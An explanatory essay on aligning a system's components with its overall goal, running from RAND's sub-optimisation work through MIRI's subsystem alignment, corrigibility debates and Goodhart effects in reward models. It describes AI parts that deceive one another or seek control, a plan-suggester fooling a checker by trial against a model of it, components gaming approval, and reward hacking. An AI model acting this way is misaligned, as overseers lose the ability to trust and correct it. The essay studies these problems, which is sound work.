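# Aligning the objectives of a system's components with its overall goal

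## Why can't every component simply pursue the overall goal?

Large systems divide their work among parts, such as a firm's departments, an army's units, or the smaller programs that often make up a computer program. Each part makes choices that affect the whole. Aligning the parts with the whole means setting the parts' objectives so that their separate choices serve the system's purpose. Economists and military analysts were writing about this problem by the early 1950s. Researchers in artificial intelligence later took it up too, because a machine that reasons and plans also has parts.

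A *component* is a part of a larger system that makes choices or produces outputs of its own; some writers call it a "subsystem". The *overall objective*, written G in formulas, is what the whole system is supposed to achieve. A *local objective* is what a single component aims at because someone assigned it that target, rewards it for reaching it, or selected it for doing so. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of an objective that nobody can measure or optimise directly.

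In a 1953 lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research*, the RAND Corporation economist Roland McKean imagined a firm that makes industrial machinery and has to get parts to its customers. Its delivery department must choose between sending them by rail and running its own trucks. The firm is the system, the department is a component, and G is the firm's profit.

The department could choose the method with the highest expected profit, if anyone could project it. Otherwise, it could choose the method that brings in the most revenue or makes the most deliveries at a given cost, or the one with the lowest cost for a given number of deliveries. McKean called any such test a "criterion" and pointed out that in practice it is almost always a proxy that analysts hope will lead to what the firm wants.

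Even "profit" is an ambiguous goal. One policy may earn more this year, another may earn more in five years, and a third may offer higher profits every year but with some risk of enormous losses. Choosing the most profitable policy means maximising some function of timing and risk that the managers have never written down.

### What stands in the way

An objective can be hard to optimise directly because the computation is too large, the component cannot observe the result, or the result arrives too late or too noisily to guide decisions.

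The simplest of these obstacles is the number of combinations. A firm with twenty departments and ten options in each has 10<sup>20</sup> combinations to compare, even before accounting for uncertainty about the market. Nobody compares all possible purchases at once, even though, as McKean observed, bookkeepers, overhead cranes, pianos and gumdrops all compete for the purchasing agent's money.

Giving every component the same goal does not necessarily make the problem easier. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) shows this for agents that act over a limited number of steps and earn one common reward, but each see only their own observations. A planner has to work out all the agents' instructions in advance. For a single agent that sees the full state, planning takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable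 rate with the size of the problem. For a single agent with a partial view, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably rules out a polynomial-time method. For two agents with separate partial views, it is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions can take exponential time even to check. No polynomial-time method exists for this version, and the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time.

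The proof converts a tiling puzzle into a planning problem. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of given types can fill an n-by-n grid, under rules about which types may sit beside or above which. In the planning version, two squares are chosen at random, and each agent sees the coordinates of one of them and names a tile. The pair earns 0 if the two answers could belong to a single legal tiling and −1 if they could not. Neither agent knows which square the other saw, so they can guarantee 0 only if both sets of instructions contain the same complete, legal tiling. Choosing the two squares takes only about 4 log n coin flips, so a planning problem with a short description can encode an exponentially large puzzle.

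The two agents in this construction have the same goal but, according to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), they lack a common belief state, a shared summary of what has probably happened so far. A channel that made every observation public would turn the problem back into a centralised one. The theorem is also about worst cases, and real problems often have structure that makes them easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) identifies classes of problems that range in difficulty from NEXP to polynomial time, depending on conditions such as whether one agent's actions affect another's surroundings. Some problems with a shared goal are therefore tractable, but sharing the goal is not enough to make them so.

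The second obstacle, as that result shows, is that a component may not see how its work affects the overall goal. The delivery department sees freight bills and the occasional angry letter, but not the customer who changed supplier without complaining, and the annual profit figure mixes its own work with everyone else's. Economists call a group in this position a *team* if its members have common interests and beliefs, control different decisions and may have different information (Radner, 2018). Herbert Simon wrote in *Organizations and Markets* (1991) that the profit motive reaches into large organisations "only by indirect means", but that they are often highly effective all the same.

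Having the missing information somewhere in the system doesn't help much either. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with three or more agents, the planning problem stays NEXP-complete even when the agents' combined observations determine the state exactly. Their proof adds a third agent that sees everything but can do nothing, roughly like an auditor without authority.

The remaining obstacle is delay and noise, for which there is a good deal of field evidence, mostly from online platforms. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Its standard case is a change to a ranking algorithm. The platform wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily users in six months, but it has only seven days of clicks, likes and return visits to judge by. Typical experiments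 last between three days and three months, so teams rely on short-run proxies and extrapolate.

Short-term results usually lead to the same decision as long-term ones. In 200 Netflix experiments cited by Sigerson and colleagues, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft once searched its records for an experiment in which a significant effect had later become a significant effect in the opposite direction, and found none. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had passed that of the comparison group. When Facebook began sending only relevant notifications, time spent on the site fell at first but was higher a year later. A team that relied on the early results would have cancelled both changes. It is hard to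 say how rare such reversals are, because platforms run few long experiments and choose which changes get them.

Choosing a better proxy helps only to a point. A proxy should respond readily in a short experiment and also track the long-term goal, but *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) found an inverse relation between the two.

### How a department can improve while the firm loses

Charles Hitch, also an economist at RAND, gave the problem its standard name in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953). Hitch complained to operations researchers, who use scientific methods to advise on practical decisions, that they usually adopted "the first plausible payoff function which springs to mind". Hitch thought that calculating carefully with a wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question. McKean's lecture elaborated the point by separating three ideas.

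*Full optimisation* would compare every possible use of the firm's resources at the same time, allow for every outside event, and maximise what the managers truly want. Every real analysis is an *incomplete optimisation* that falls short in all three respects. For example, the delivery department compares rail with trucks but forgets air freight. It doesn't allow for management moving the plant or for a surge in sales on the West Coast. And it minimises the cost of delivery within 48 hours because it can't work out how each method affects profit.

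*Sub-optimisation* is the special case in which someone below the top level chooses from a narrow list. Besides the ordinary incompleteness, the choice has a boundary, and costs and gains can fall outside it. To put McKean's point in symbols, let L(a) be the net gain from delivery method a that appears in the department's own accounts, and E(a) its net effect on the rest of the firm. The net gain to the whole firm is then G(a) = L(a) + E(a). The department prefers rail whenever L(rail) is greater than L(trucks), but the firm loses by that choice whenever trucks' advantage in E is larger than rail's advantage in L.

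McKean included several effects in E. Owning trucks might lower production costs by giving the firm more freedom over where to put new plants. It might instead raise other departments' costs, since moving goods off the railway can force them to ship in less than full carloads. The trucks could also carry advertising, which would benefit a different department. Suppose, with invented figures, that rail costs the delivery department $100,000 and trucks cost it $110,000, but trucks save the plant $25,000. The department would choose rail to save itself $10,000, leaving the firm $15,000 worse off than if it had chosen trucks.

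Equipment the firm already owns creates a similar problem. If the firm's only other option for its idle trucks is to sell them, their cost to the delivery department is their resale price. If another department could put them to better use, the true cost is what they would be worth there, but a delivery manager has little reason to find out. Economists know the same problem from factories, which pay for their coal but not for the extra laundry their smoke causes the neighbours. McKean mentions a partial remedy, charging departments for what they take from each other, as the US Navy did when it sold clothing and printing services to military units.

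Ratios are a separate problem. McKean distrusted measures such as sales per dollar of selling expense, licences issued per dollar spent, and letters written per typist, even where there are no spillovers. The right test is gains minus costs, and maximizing a ratio can lead to a different choice. Suppose the first $10,000 of selling effort brings in $60,000 after production costs, and a further $40,000 would bring in another $80,000. Stopping at $10,000 gives a ratio of 6 and a net gain of $50,000. Spending the further $40,000 lowers the ratio to 2.8 but raises the net gain to $90,000, so a sales department that maximizes the ratio will stop too early.

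Fixed targets fail by leaving things out. "Delivery within 48 hours" covers neither reliability nor the condition in which the parts arrive. Hitch gave a starker example in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies* (1956), a comment on the naval problem of screening ships against submarines. If the aim is to minimise the chance that a submarine gets through the screen, the best plan is to keep all the ships in harbour. If that is ruled out, the best plan is to use a few extremely dense screens, but then too little shipping may get across the Atlantic. Hitch took the need for repeated fixes as a sign that the criterion itself was wrong.

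Principia Cybernetica Web's *Suboptimization* defines the term with the example of a city that optimises its streetcars when it wants good public transport overall, and notes that solving every such sub-problem correctly will usually still not optimise the whole. But when the total is the sum of what the parts contribute and they compete only for a shared budget, solving the parts for each possible split of the budget does solve the whole. Danskin's *On Suboptimization* (1966) notes this exception, then gives a case with an opponent where the approach fails.

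Hitch and McKean accepted sub-optimisation by departments. McKean (1957), in *Criteria of efficiency in government expenditures*, treats dividing problems into manageable pieces as inevitable. Hitch thought analysts could reduce problems to a workable size and still get valid answers, provided that the low-level criterion was consistent with the higher-level one. But this consistency was hard to ensure. McKean conceded that some incomplete optimisations may do worse than flipping coins, and Hitch admitted that the field had no systematic theory for choosing criteria, only enough knowledge to tell the good ones from the very bad.

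Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant's essay on "subsystem alignment" for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes up a similar question about artificial agents and gives three reasons why an agent's parts might end up with different aims. The first, *subgoals*, is that splitting a task may be the only efficient way to do it, so a house-building agent might start a subsystem that aims only to build stairs. The second, *pointers*, is that a part built for a smaller problem can't hold the entire goal, so it relies on an indirect stand-in, which can diverge from the goal. The third, *search*, is that when designers have split a problem as far as they know how, they look through many candidate programs for one that performs well, and the program they find may itself be optimising for something else. Subgoals and pointers would have been familiar at RAND, but search is stranger because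 nobody chose the local objective.

### Four things one might ask of a component

The claim that a component should be "aligned" with its system is ambiguous. It could mean that the component should share the overall goal, rank its own options by how well they serve that goal, avoid interfering with the other components, or have no goal.

A delivery manager who *shares the goal* wants only the firm's profit, like a member of Radner's team. But sharing the goal doesn't change what a component can observe or compute. A manager who sees only the freight bills may still choose rail when trucks would have been more profitable for the firm.

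*Ranking options as the goal would* requires the local objective L to rank option a above option b exactly when G does, with the other components' actions held fixed. A department can meet this condition without calculating profit. It has to count its own costs and revenues plus the effects of its choice on the plant and the other departments. Everything else in the firm's accounts is the same whether the parts travel by rail or truck, so it doesn't affect the comparison. McKean similarly advises the sub-optimiser to use the sort of criterion that top executives would use if they had to examine that particular problem. But the correct ranking can change when the other components' actions change. If the plant moves, the ranking of rail and trucks may reverse, and a local objective that was right last year would then be wrong.

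*Not obstructing other components* is a different demand from ranking options correctly, rather than a weaker version of it. A department that picks a slow, expensive delivery method meets it as long as nobody else's work suffers. A department that ranks its options correctly will sometimes violate it. For example, if trucks add $5,000 to another department's shipping bill but gain the firm $20,000 overall, the trucks rank higher under G. MIRI's phrase for what to avoid, subsystems "working at cross purposes", describes open conflict between parts better than it describes a case like this one.

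The last option is a component with *no goal*. Demski and Garrabrant describe this as searching over ways to make stairs without making something that cares about stairs. In the machinery firm, it might be a printed table that assigns heavy consignments to rail and light ones to trucks. The table still reflects the objective of whoever drew it up, and if that was the lowest freight bill, it repeats the mistake with every shipment. But it won't find new ways to cut freight costs at the plant's expense, as a keen delivery manager might.

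## Must every component want what the whole system wants?

The stair-building example comes from *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), which argues that no agent thinks in a single step. An agent has to break a problem it can't yet solve into smaller computations, and if some of those pursue their own objectives, the agent may have opponents inside itself as well as outside. Demski and Garrabrant want a unified system whose parts don't work against each other. But they don't ask every part to pursue the whole system's goal, because a part that carried the entire goal would be no smaller than the system it was meant to help.

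### Parts that deceive each other

MIRI's version of the essay begins with a deliberately crude agent made of two parts. One forms beliefs and aims only to make them accurate. The other chooses actions and relies on those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. Suppose the acting part aims to make money. It can raise its score by earning more, or by getting the belief-forming part to overestimate the bank balance. If the acting part is much more capable than the belief-forming part, deception may be easier.

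Garrabrant explained in the comments that the belief-forming part could cause trouble too. If it were very capable and its only goal were accuracy, it might accept some errors now to mislead whatever relies on its beliefs into giving it more control. It could then use that control to make the world more predictable, for instance by destroying anything surprising.

The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought missing information was a bigger issue in this design than the parts' differing goals. The belief-forming part can't observe the agent's own actions. If it could, it could easily tell an agent that is improving the world from one that is feeding itself false observations. Giving both parts the same goal would leave them little to gain by deceiving each other, but it wouldn't supply that information, just as a delivery manager wouldn't learn which customers had left by wanting the firm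 to profit.

Garrabrant also doubted that the story was realistic. A sensible designer would ask for beliefs that are more accurate than any slightly altered version of them, rather than beliefs that match the world by any means available. But the two aims lead to the same behaviour in a weak system, so a search for a system with the first aim could find one with the second. Garrabrant still called the story "pretty unrealistic" and thought a real system much more likely to go off in some random direction. People would have to understand a lot more before they could build a system that failed in such an orderly way. That isn't very reassuring, but it means the example is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

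It illustrates a design that works only while its parts are about equally capable. In *Robustness to Scale*, Garrabrant (2018) had already named the property such a design lacks, *robustness to relative scale*. Garrabrant also required that a design keep working when the whole system becomes more capable, and fail harmlessly when the system is less capable than planned. In the example for relative scale, one component suggests plans and another checks them for problems. If only the suggester improves, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

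Suppose, for illustration, that the checker misses 1% of bad plans, independently from one plan to the next. A suggester that produces a single bad plan has a 1% chance of getting it through. If it can first try out 500 bad plans on an accurate model of the checker, its chance of finding at least one that passes is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 99%, even though the checker's error rate hasn't changed.

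A milder version occurs in generative adversarial networks, where one neural network produces fakes, such as images, and a second tries to tell them from real ones. If either network becomes too much better than the other, the training signal disappears and learning can fail.

Some readers doubted that relative scale mattered as much as the other two requirements. The commenter adamShimi saw no general reason to expect components to differ much in power, especially when the same method trains them. Another commenter on *Robustness to Scale* thought designers could often measure relative capabilities, and that it might be enough to assume one more training step doesn't make a model much better. The reply was that this assumption covers only one skill at a time. A system that trains on both sides of an asymmetric game, such as writing plans and finding faults in them, can improve faster at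 one side than the other.

Measurement seems a fair answer as long as somebody keeps measuring. But if parts with different goals are holding each other in check, the check has to work at every level of capability the system reaches. MIRI's essay warns against relying on an agent to outsmart its own parts without a strong account of why it always can. This is a good reason to avoid conflict between parts, but not to make them share a goal, since parts that merely stay out of each other's way would be just as safe.

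### The stairs and the house

Dividing up a task can unintentionally set a system's parts against each other. When designing a house, a sub-agent that cares only about stairs may put an excellent staircase where the kitchen should go. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that wants to save the world and needs money to do it, so it starts a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent might then suggest plans that appear only to make money but would in fact destroy the world to make even more.

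How a suggestion looks matters because the outer agent chooses which suggestions to follow. Demski and Garrabrant ask how an agent that can't hand over its entire goal can get a subsystem to carry out a task, and not just "convince the wider system" that it has. Suppose a house-builder wants a good staircase but can only reward plans that it rates highly. An honest plan would produce a staircase of quality 7, and the house-builder would rate it 7. A plan that hides a rotten beam behind fresh plaster would produce a staircase of quality 4, but the house-builder would rate it 9. A stair-builder that aims for the highest rating will hide the rotten beam. One that wanted a good house would choose the honest plan, because hiding the beam would make the house worse.

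Giving a stair-building subsystem the same goal as the house-building agent it serves would put a second house-builder inside the first, leaving the problem no smaller. An agent that builds a *successor* can at least hope the successor will learn its values, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this makes no sense for a subsystem, which has to be smaller than the agent it serves. Their dilemma is that a subgoal should "point back" to the main goal, so that the stair-builder cares about stairs only in the context of houses, yet must also be smaller than the main goal.

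A component doesn't have to share the system's goal. It mainly needs to rank its own options by how well they serve that goal. Suppose a house-builder has settled the floor plan and budget and now has to choose a staircase. The roof and plumbing are the same whichever staircase goes in, so the best choice depends on a few facts, such as the height between floors, the space available, and whether anyone in the household has trouble climbing. An objective built from those facts is much simpler than the goal of a good house and still puts the staircases in the right order.

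This approach has two weaknesses. First, the ranking can go out of date, since a new floor plan may call for a different staircase and someone has to tell the stair-builder. Second, the objective is small only while the stair-builder has few options, and a component that can do more needs more of the overall goal. If the stair-builder can also take money from the kitchen budget or plaster over a rotten beam, then to rank its options correctly it has to know what the kitchen is worth and how much the house-builder relies on honest reports.

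Demski and Garrabrant think the problem might not be very hard for parts that people design completely, or for subgoals that an AI sets up explicitly. They worry more about parts found by search, such as trained models with objectives nobody chose.

### How much of the goal does a limited component need?

Several comments on the 2018 essay propose, in effect, limiting a component's options. Shah objected that the argument assumes subagents with long-term goals. A component could instead pursue its subgoal for a limited time, with a restricted set of actions, or using only "normal" strategies. Shah gave the example of writing a blog post, when Shah just aims to write a good post and doesn't typically think about how it contributes to anything larger. Yet Shah doesn't recheck every word or compress each sentence to hold as much information as possible.

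Shah wasn't sure why he doesn't recheck every word of a post, and suggested two explanations. One is that the subgoal has a time limit built into it. For a component, a time limit would mainly help to avoid obstructing others. A stair-builder that stops on Friday can do limited damage, and it can stop without knowing anything about houses. The other explanation is that rechecking every word would be a new strategy, so Shah judges it by his overall goals and not just by the goal of writing a good post. This comes closer to ranking options as the whole system would, because something that holds the full goal makes the unusual decisions. The stair-builder could fit a standard staircase without asking but would have to ask before knocking down a wall. People refer back to their main goal in this way all the time, and it takes little effort. However, something has to recognise which strategies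 are unusual, and a component that works for approval would benefit from making its strategies look ordinary.

The commenter nostalgebraist, who built machine-learning models at work, asked whether "subsystem alignment" covered every case in which a part optimises the wrong measure or only cases with very intelligent parts. Engineers deal with the ordinary cases constantly and often satisfactorily. A model may overfit, learning accidents of its training data, or its training target may differ from what its maker wants. But it can affect the world only through its output channel, which engineers can restrict from outside the model. One of nostalgebraist's models did little more than choose which of a set of items to show a user, and nostalgebraist thought that not much could go wrong even if a superhuman AI replaced it, as long as the channel stayed the same.

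That seems right about catastrophes, at least when the items themselves are harmless, but it is less convincing about ordinary losses. YouTube's ranking system also has a narrow channel, since it only chooses what to show people. If it had been optimized for watch time over three weeks, it would still have kept the "trashy" videos that reduced the company's watch time in the longer run. Narrowing the channel limits how badly a component can obstruct the rest of the system, but it doesn't make the component rank its options correctly.

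David Manheim, replying to nostalgebraist, made a similar point more generally. The discussion assumes that the system can't pass its full objective to the subsystem, so the subsystem's goal will be underspecified however intelligent the subsystem is. Manheim accepted that engineers can correct for simple statistical error in a measure, but only once they have a well-defined goal. Mistakes about cause and effect remain until someone corrects the causal model, and a component that actively games its measure is a much worse problem. When another commenter suggested looking at how shareholders align managers and managers align their staff, Manheim replied that the economic theory of such relationships assumes that someone can turn the goal into a good metric, which is what is in doubt here.

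Manheim and nostalgebraist can both be right. There is always a gap between a component's objective and the system's goal, and how much harm it does depends on what the component can do. Picking the better of two staircases takes one bit of information about what the house needs, and picking the best of a thousand takes about ten, which a designer can often supply. But a component that acts freely in the world has options that nobody has listed, and Manheim's objection then fully applies to any hope of making the component rank every option according to the system's goal.

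### The constraints that come with a means to an end

John Wentworth and David Lorell think that a subgoal, properly understood, already contains much of what Demski and Garrabrant were looking for. In *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025), they imagine someone whose only goal is to bake one chocolate cake. This is a *terminal* goal, which the baker wants for its own sake, so the baker doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done.

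But there is no cocoa powder in the cupboard, so the baker has to go out for some. Getting cocoa is an *instrumental* goal, which matters only as far as it helps with the cake. A melted oven or eggs broken in the rush to the shop would now be a disaster, because the baker still needs both. The instrumental goal therefore comes with an implicit constraint that pursuing it shouldn't make the other steps towards the cake much harder.

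The next example is a restaurant, where a chef bakes the cake because a customer ordered it and the terminal goal is the restaurant's long-term success. The chef doesn't know what tomorrow's customers will want, and so has to keep ingredients and tools usable for many possible dishes. There are also other chefs, so anyone who uses some of the eggs has to put the rest back where the others will look for them, or say where they are. The constraints now include being predictable and keeping others informed.

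Wentworth and Lorell noticed that this list resembles *corrigibility*, the AI safety term for a system's willingness to let people correct, modify or shut it down. The list also bears on an old worry about AI, that many different goals call for the same resources. In the restaurant, these are clean plates, counter space and money. A chef with the cake as a terminal goal has reason to grab them all at the start, while one with the cake as an instrumental goal has reason to leave them for colleagues, and to wipe down a counter when that is easy to do.

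They go further and suggest that an AI might do without a terminal goal, and have only instrumental goals at every level, including the top. Their reasoning is that if nearly every goal depends on the same few resources, a component that keeps those resources available will rarely interfere with the others, whatever their goals are.

Answering questions about the post, Wentworth and Lorell explained that each instrumental goal is an optimisation problem with constraints. A component chooses the action a that maximises its own subgoal s(a), but only from the set C of actions that leave the other subgoals about as achievable as before. They hope that roughly the same C will apply to many subgoals and terminal goals. Nobody has yet worked out what C contains. To find out, they plan to take a class of optimisation problems, split them into subproblems, write down the hidden constraints, and look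 for patterns. They also suggest training a system to work alongside many copies of itself on shared goals and observing the results.

A commenter explained why C would be valuable if it existed. A component can protect the main goal by checking each planned action against it in advance, but when several components work at once, the combinations of their actions need checking. Ten components with five possible actions each have 5<sup>10</sup> combinations, or nearly ten million. If every component keeps to local and reversible actions, the system can check just the fifty actions one at a time. This restriction also eases the dilemma about pointing back, because the cocoa-buyer doesn't need to know anything about cake, only to leave the eggs, the milk and the oven alone.

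This argument supports one possible requirement for a component, that it not obstruct the others, and gives the best account of why a system would want that. But not obstructing others can't replace ranking options as the overall goal would. Another commenter gave the example of a head chef who closes the restaurant for renovation. None of the other chefs can work or achieve their subgoals until it reopens. A strict rule against obstruction would forbid the closure, even though it may be the right decision for the restaurant.

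The commenter who had explained the value of C expected strict constraints to be "brittle or crippling", and preferred a component that has a rough sense of what is normal and asks someone in charge when a plan falls outside it. This approach is close to Shah's idea about new strategies, and it needs someone in charge who holds the main goal. Wentworth and Lorell replied that they didn't particularly expect hard constraints either and had used them to illustrate the concept. They were happy to restate the concept in terms of a virtual market with property rights, which had come up in the same discussion.

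### Would a more capable part stay cooperative?

The commenter who raised the most damaging objection accepted most of the argument. They agreed that an agent has good reason to make its parts corrigible, since no agent wants limbs that resist it. Their objection was that this explains what the agent wants, but doesn't show that anyone can build an AI that behaves like a limb, or that the AI would keep behaving like one after becoming vastly more powerful than whatever supervises it.

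The same commenter pointed out that the chefs in the restaurant all work towards the same end. Two agents who know they share a goal will naturally tell each other where the eggs are, so the distinction between instrumental and terminal goals isn't needed to explain their cooperation. If so, the restaurant example partly supports giving components a shared goal, and is weaker evidence than it seems that components without one would cooperate. The commenter also predicted that an AI with only instrumental goals would be fairly easy to make and would turn the universe into batteries, computers and robots, because those are useful for almost anything.

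Wentworth and Lorell answered that this objection mistook a claim about subgoals for one about subagents. The constraints are part of the problem the component is solving. Turning the universe into batteries would interfere with many other subgoals, so the constraints would rule it out. The component might still build batteries on a large scale, but in a way that left other plans intact and made the batteries easy for others to use.

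This answer deals with the batteries if the constraints are the right ones, but it gives little help with the harder question. A component that really solves the constrained problem will behave well at any level of ability. The objection was about whether anyone can make such a component, rather than one that looks the same until it is strong enough to ignore the constraints, and nobody yet has a method for doing so. Another commenter thought the reasoning would fail as soon as one agent had a decisive advantage over all the others, because their goals could no longer constrain it. This is the problem of relative scale again, and it applies to a component that cooperates because others can make trouble for it, but not to one whose own goal includes the constraints.

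It is also unclear whose subgoals the constraints protect. One commenter noted that a chef's constraints do little to keep the kitchen liveable for cockroaches. The chef avoids obstructing the other chefs because their work serves the restaurant, and that reason doesn't extend to cockroaches. This may not matter much inside a single system, since the constraints cover everything the system cares about. It matters a great deal for the proposal to drop the terminal goal, because something else would then have to determine whose subgoals to protect.

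### Subgoals inside a single mind

The argument resumed in May 2026 with Steven Byrnes's *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*. Byrnes looked for a precise definition of manipulation that an AI could use to avoid it, and found none that worked. He grouped Wentworth and Lorell's idea with proposals to minimise an AI's impact on the world, and objected that these can't distinguish good advice from manipulation. Both change what a person is trying to do, and so can true facts. A rule against obstructing other people's goals does little to restrict actions that change those goals.

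Wentworth answers with an argument that some solution must exist. Suppose that a general intelligence solves problems recursively, splitting each one into subproblems and handing them to copies of itself. A copy working on subgoal A could often make faster progress by replacing another copy's subgoal B with A. If copies did this regularly, the system would never finish anything complicated. Wentworth expects that powerful general AI is possible, and infers that it must have some way to stop its components from manipulating each other. He concedes that the argument is "frustratingly non-constructive", since it doesn't indicate what the solution is.

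This argument comes closest to answering the limb objection, but it is only a partial answer. A working system requires only that interference be rare or mild enough to tolerate, not that there be none. The components in the argument are also copies of one another, with similar abilities. A method that keeps equals from overwriting each other's subgoals might not protect a human supervisor from a much more capable AI.

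Byrnes doubted that minds have components of this kind, and gave the example of someone who wants to look nice tonight and has ten minutes to dry a wet wool sweater. The dryer's hottest setting would dry the sweater in time but shrink it. According to Byrnes, no separate part of the mind is working on drying, so there is no part that could delete the goal of looking nice. The person attends to drying for a while, much as someone looking at a large painting attends to one corner, and the larger purpose stays active in the background and takes precedence when the two conflict.

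Wentworth thought the real danger was that drying the sweater would take attention that other goals needed. People do get absorbed in a subgoal and forget what it was for. Byrnes agreed that this sometimes happens, but said that people notice afterwards that they missed what they really wanted, feel bad, and learn to avoid the mistake.

A commenter with a similar view cited recordings of brain activity, which suggest that people turn most of their mind to one subgoal at a time. The same rewards then train the pursuit of both the subgoal and the main goal. An AI could work this way too, or it could start separate subagents and face the problem Wentworth described. If Byrnes and this commenter are right, human minds largely escape Demski and Garrabrant's dilemma. Unlike in a firm with twenty departments working at once, the whole agent pursues each subgoal in turn and has the full goal at hand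 throughout, so no subgoal needs a smaller agent to pursue it.

Even a mind that does one thing at a time needs something to stop the current task from overriding its other goals. Another commenter observed that a person who needs to buy food will consider tying a string around a finger as a reminder, but won't consider vomiting to become hungrier and so buy more, though both plans would work by influencing the person's later self. The commenter's explanation was that the person dislikes vomiting, thinks it unhealthy, and doesn't stop caring about health while thinking about groceries. This supports having components share the whole system's goal, but the example is a single mind, the one setting where sharing it takes almost no effort. A separate grocery-ordering program would take health into account only as far as its designer had thought to include it.

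## How far can a proxy diverge from the goal it stands for?

A grocery-ordering program can't measure its owner's health, so it needs a proxy, such as the share of fruit and vegetables in the basket. That share may track health quite well among the baskets people normally buy. But the program looks for the basket with the highest score, which may be one that nobody would normally buy, such as forty kilos of cabbage.

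The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong as a general rule, since plenty of targets do some good. How much good they do depends on why the proxy and the goal differ, and on how hard someone optimizes the proxy.

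### Four Goodhart effects

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses the term *Goodhart effect* for cases where the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapses because of optimisation. It distinguishes four kinds by their cause.

In the *regressional* effect, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. The student with the top mark in an exam is probably not quite as good as the mark suggests. In the *extremal* effect, very high scores occur under conditions unlike those in which anyone observed the link between the proxy and the goal. For example, the relationship between wind speed and height near the ground changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere.

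In the *causal* effect, the optimiser's own action breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. A teacher who writes down higher grades raises the measure of learning without anyone learning more. In the *adversarial* effect, someone with different goals exploits the proxy. The usual example, which may be a legend, is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

The four effects often occur together, but they need different fixes. Averaging the scores from two exams would reduce the effect of luck, but a more accurate count of dead cobras would not have stopped people from breeding them.

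### When the error is ordinary noise

The regressional effect is the easiest to calculate. Let the proxy be M = G + X, where G is the goal and X is an error. Suppose G and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean zero and variance σ². The best prediction of G from a score m is then m times the covariance of G and M, divided by the variance of M. The covariance is σ², because X is independent of G. The variance of M is 2σ², so the predicted goal value is m/2.

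So baskets that score 10 points above the mean are, on average, only 5 points healthier than the mean. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. In this simple case it leads to disappointment but not to worse decisions, because a basket that scores 20 is still a better choice than one that scores 10.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If the goal has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, the average goal value among options scoring above a high threshold m is approximately m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c). With equal variances and no covariance, this is m/2 again. As long as the goal varies more than the error, the factor multiplying m is positive, so the average goal value keeps rising with the proxy.

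The correlation between proxy and goal among the top-scoring options falls towards zero. Those options have nearly the same score, so one that does better on the goal usually has an error that inflates its score less. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation "benign" because performance on the goal keeps improving even as the proxy becomes less informative.

### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if the error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. Most errors may be small, but a few are huge. Financial returns are heavy-tailed.

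In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a proxy score whose error is independent of the goal and has a much heavier tail. They prove that as the required score rises, the average goal value among the options that reach it returns to the average for all options. An extremely high score is much more likely to come from a large error than from a high goal value, so it tells us almost nothing about goal value. If the error's tail is light enough and the goal has no upper limit, the average goal value among the options that reach the required score instead grows without limit. The word "catastrophic" slightly overstates the heavy-tailed result, in which optimisation achieves nothing rather than doing harm.

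Kwa and colleagues considered language models trained on human feedback. In this method, a *reward model* learns from people's ratings and then scores the language model's outputs. Training usually includes a penalty for changing the language model too much, with the change measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between its old and new output probabilities. The hope is that a model close to the original can't go far wrong.

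When rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little divergence from the reference model. One way is for the model to produce outputs with rewards above a high threshold t with probability c/t, for a chosen constant c. These outputs add at least about c to the average reward however high t is, but as t grows they become so rare that the divergence approaches zero.

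For example, suppose the original chance of a reward above x is x<sup>−3</sup>. Producing rewards above 1,000 once in 100 outputs, instead of once in a billion, raises the average reward by about 15 and the KL divergence by 0.15 nats. Producing rewards above a million once in 100,000 outputs raises the average by the same amount but the KL divergence by only 0.0003 nats. If the chance were e<sup>−x</sup>, which is light-tailed, either change would raise the average by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty would more likely produce a different kind of model.

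They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model, the scores were approximately normal. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found little evidence of heavy tails. If the chat model had produced the best text from that search in 1% of its outputs, its average reward would have risen by less than 0.03, and its KL divergence from the original model would have been over 13 nats.

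The optimistic theorems of Kwa and colleagues may not apply to reward models. They require a model's errors to be independent of the quality of the outputs, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors aren't. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found in 2023 that optimising a reward model for long enough makes the true quality of the outputs fall.

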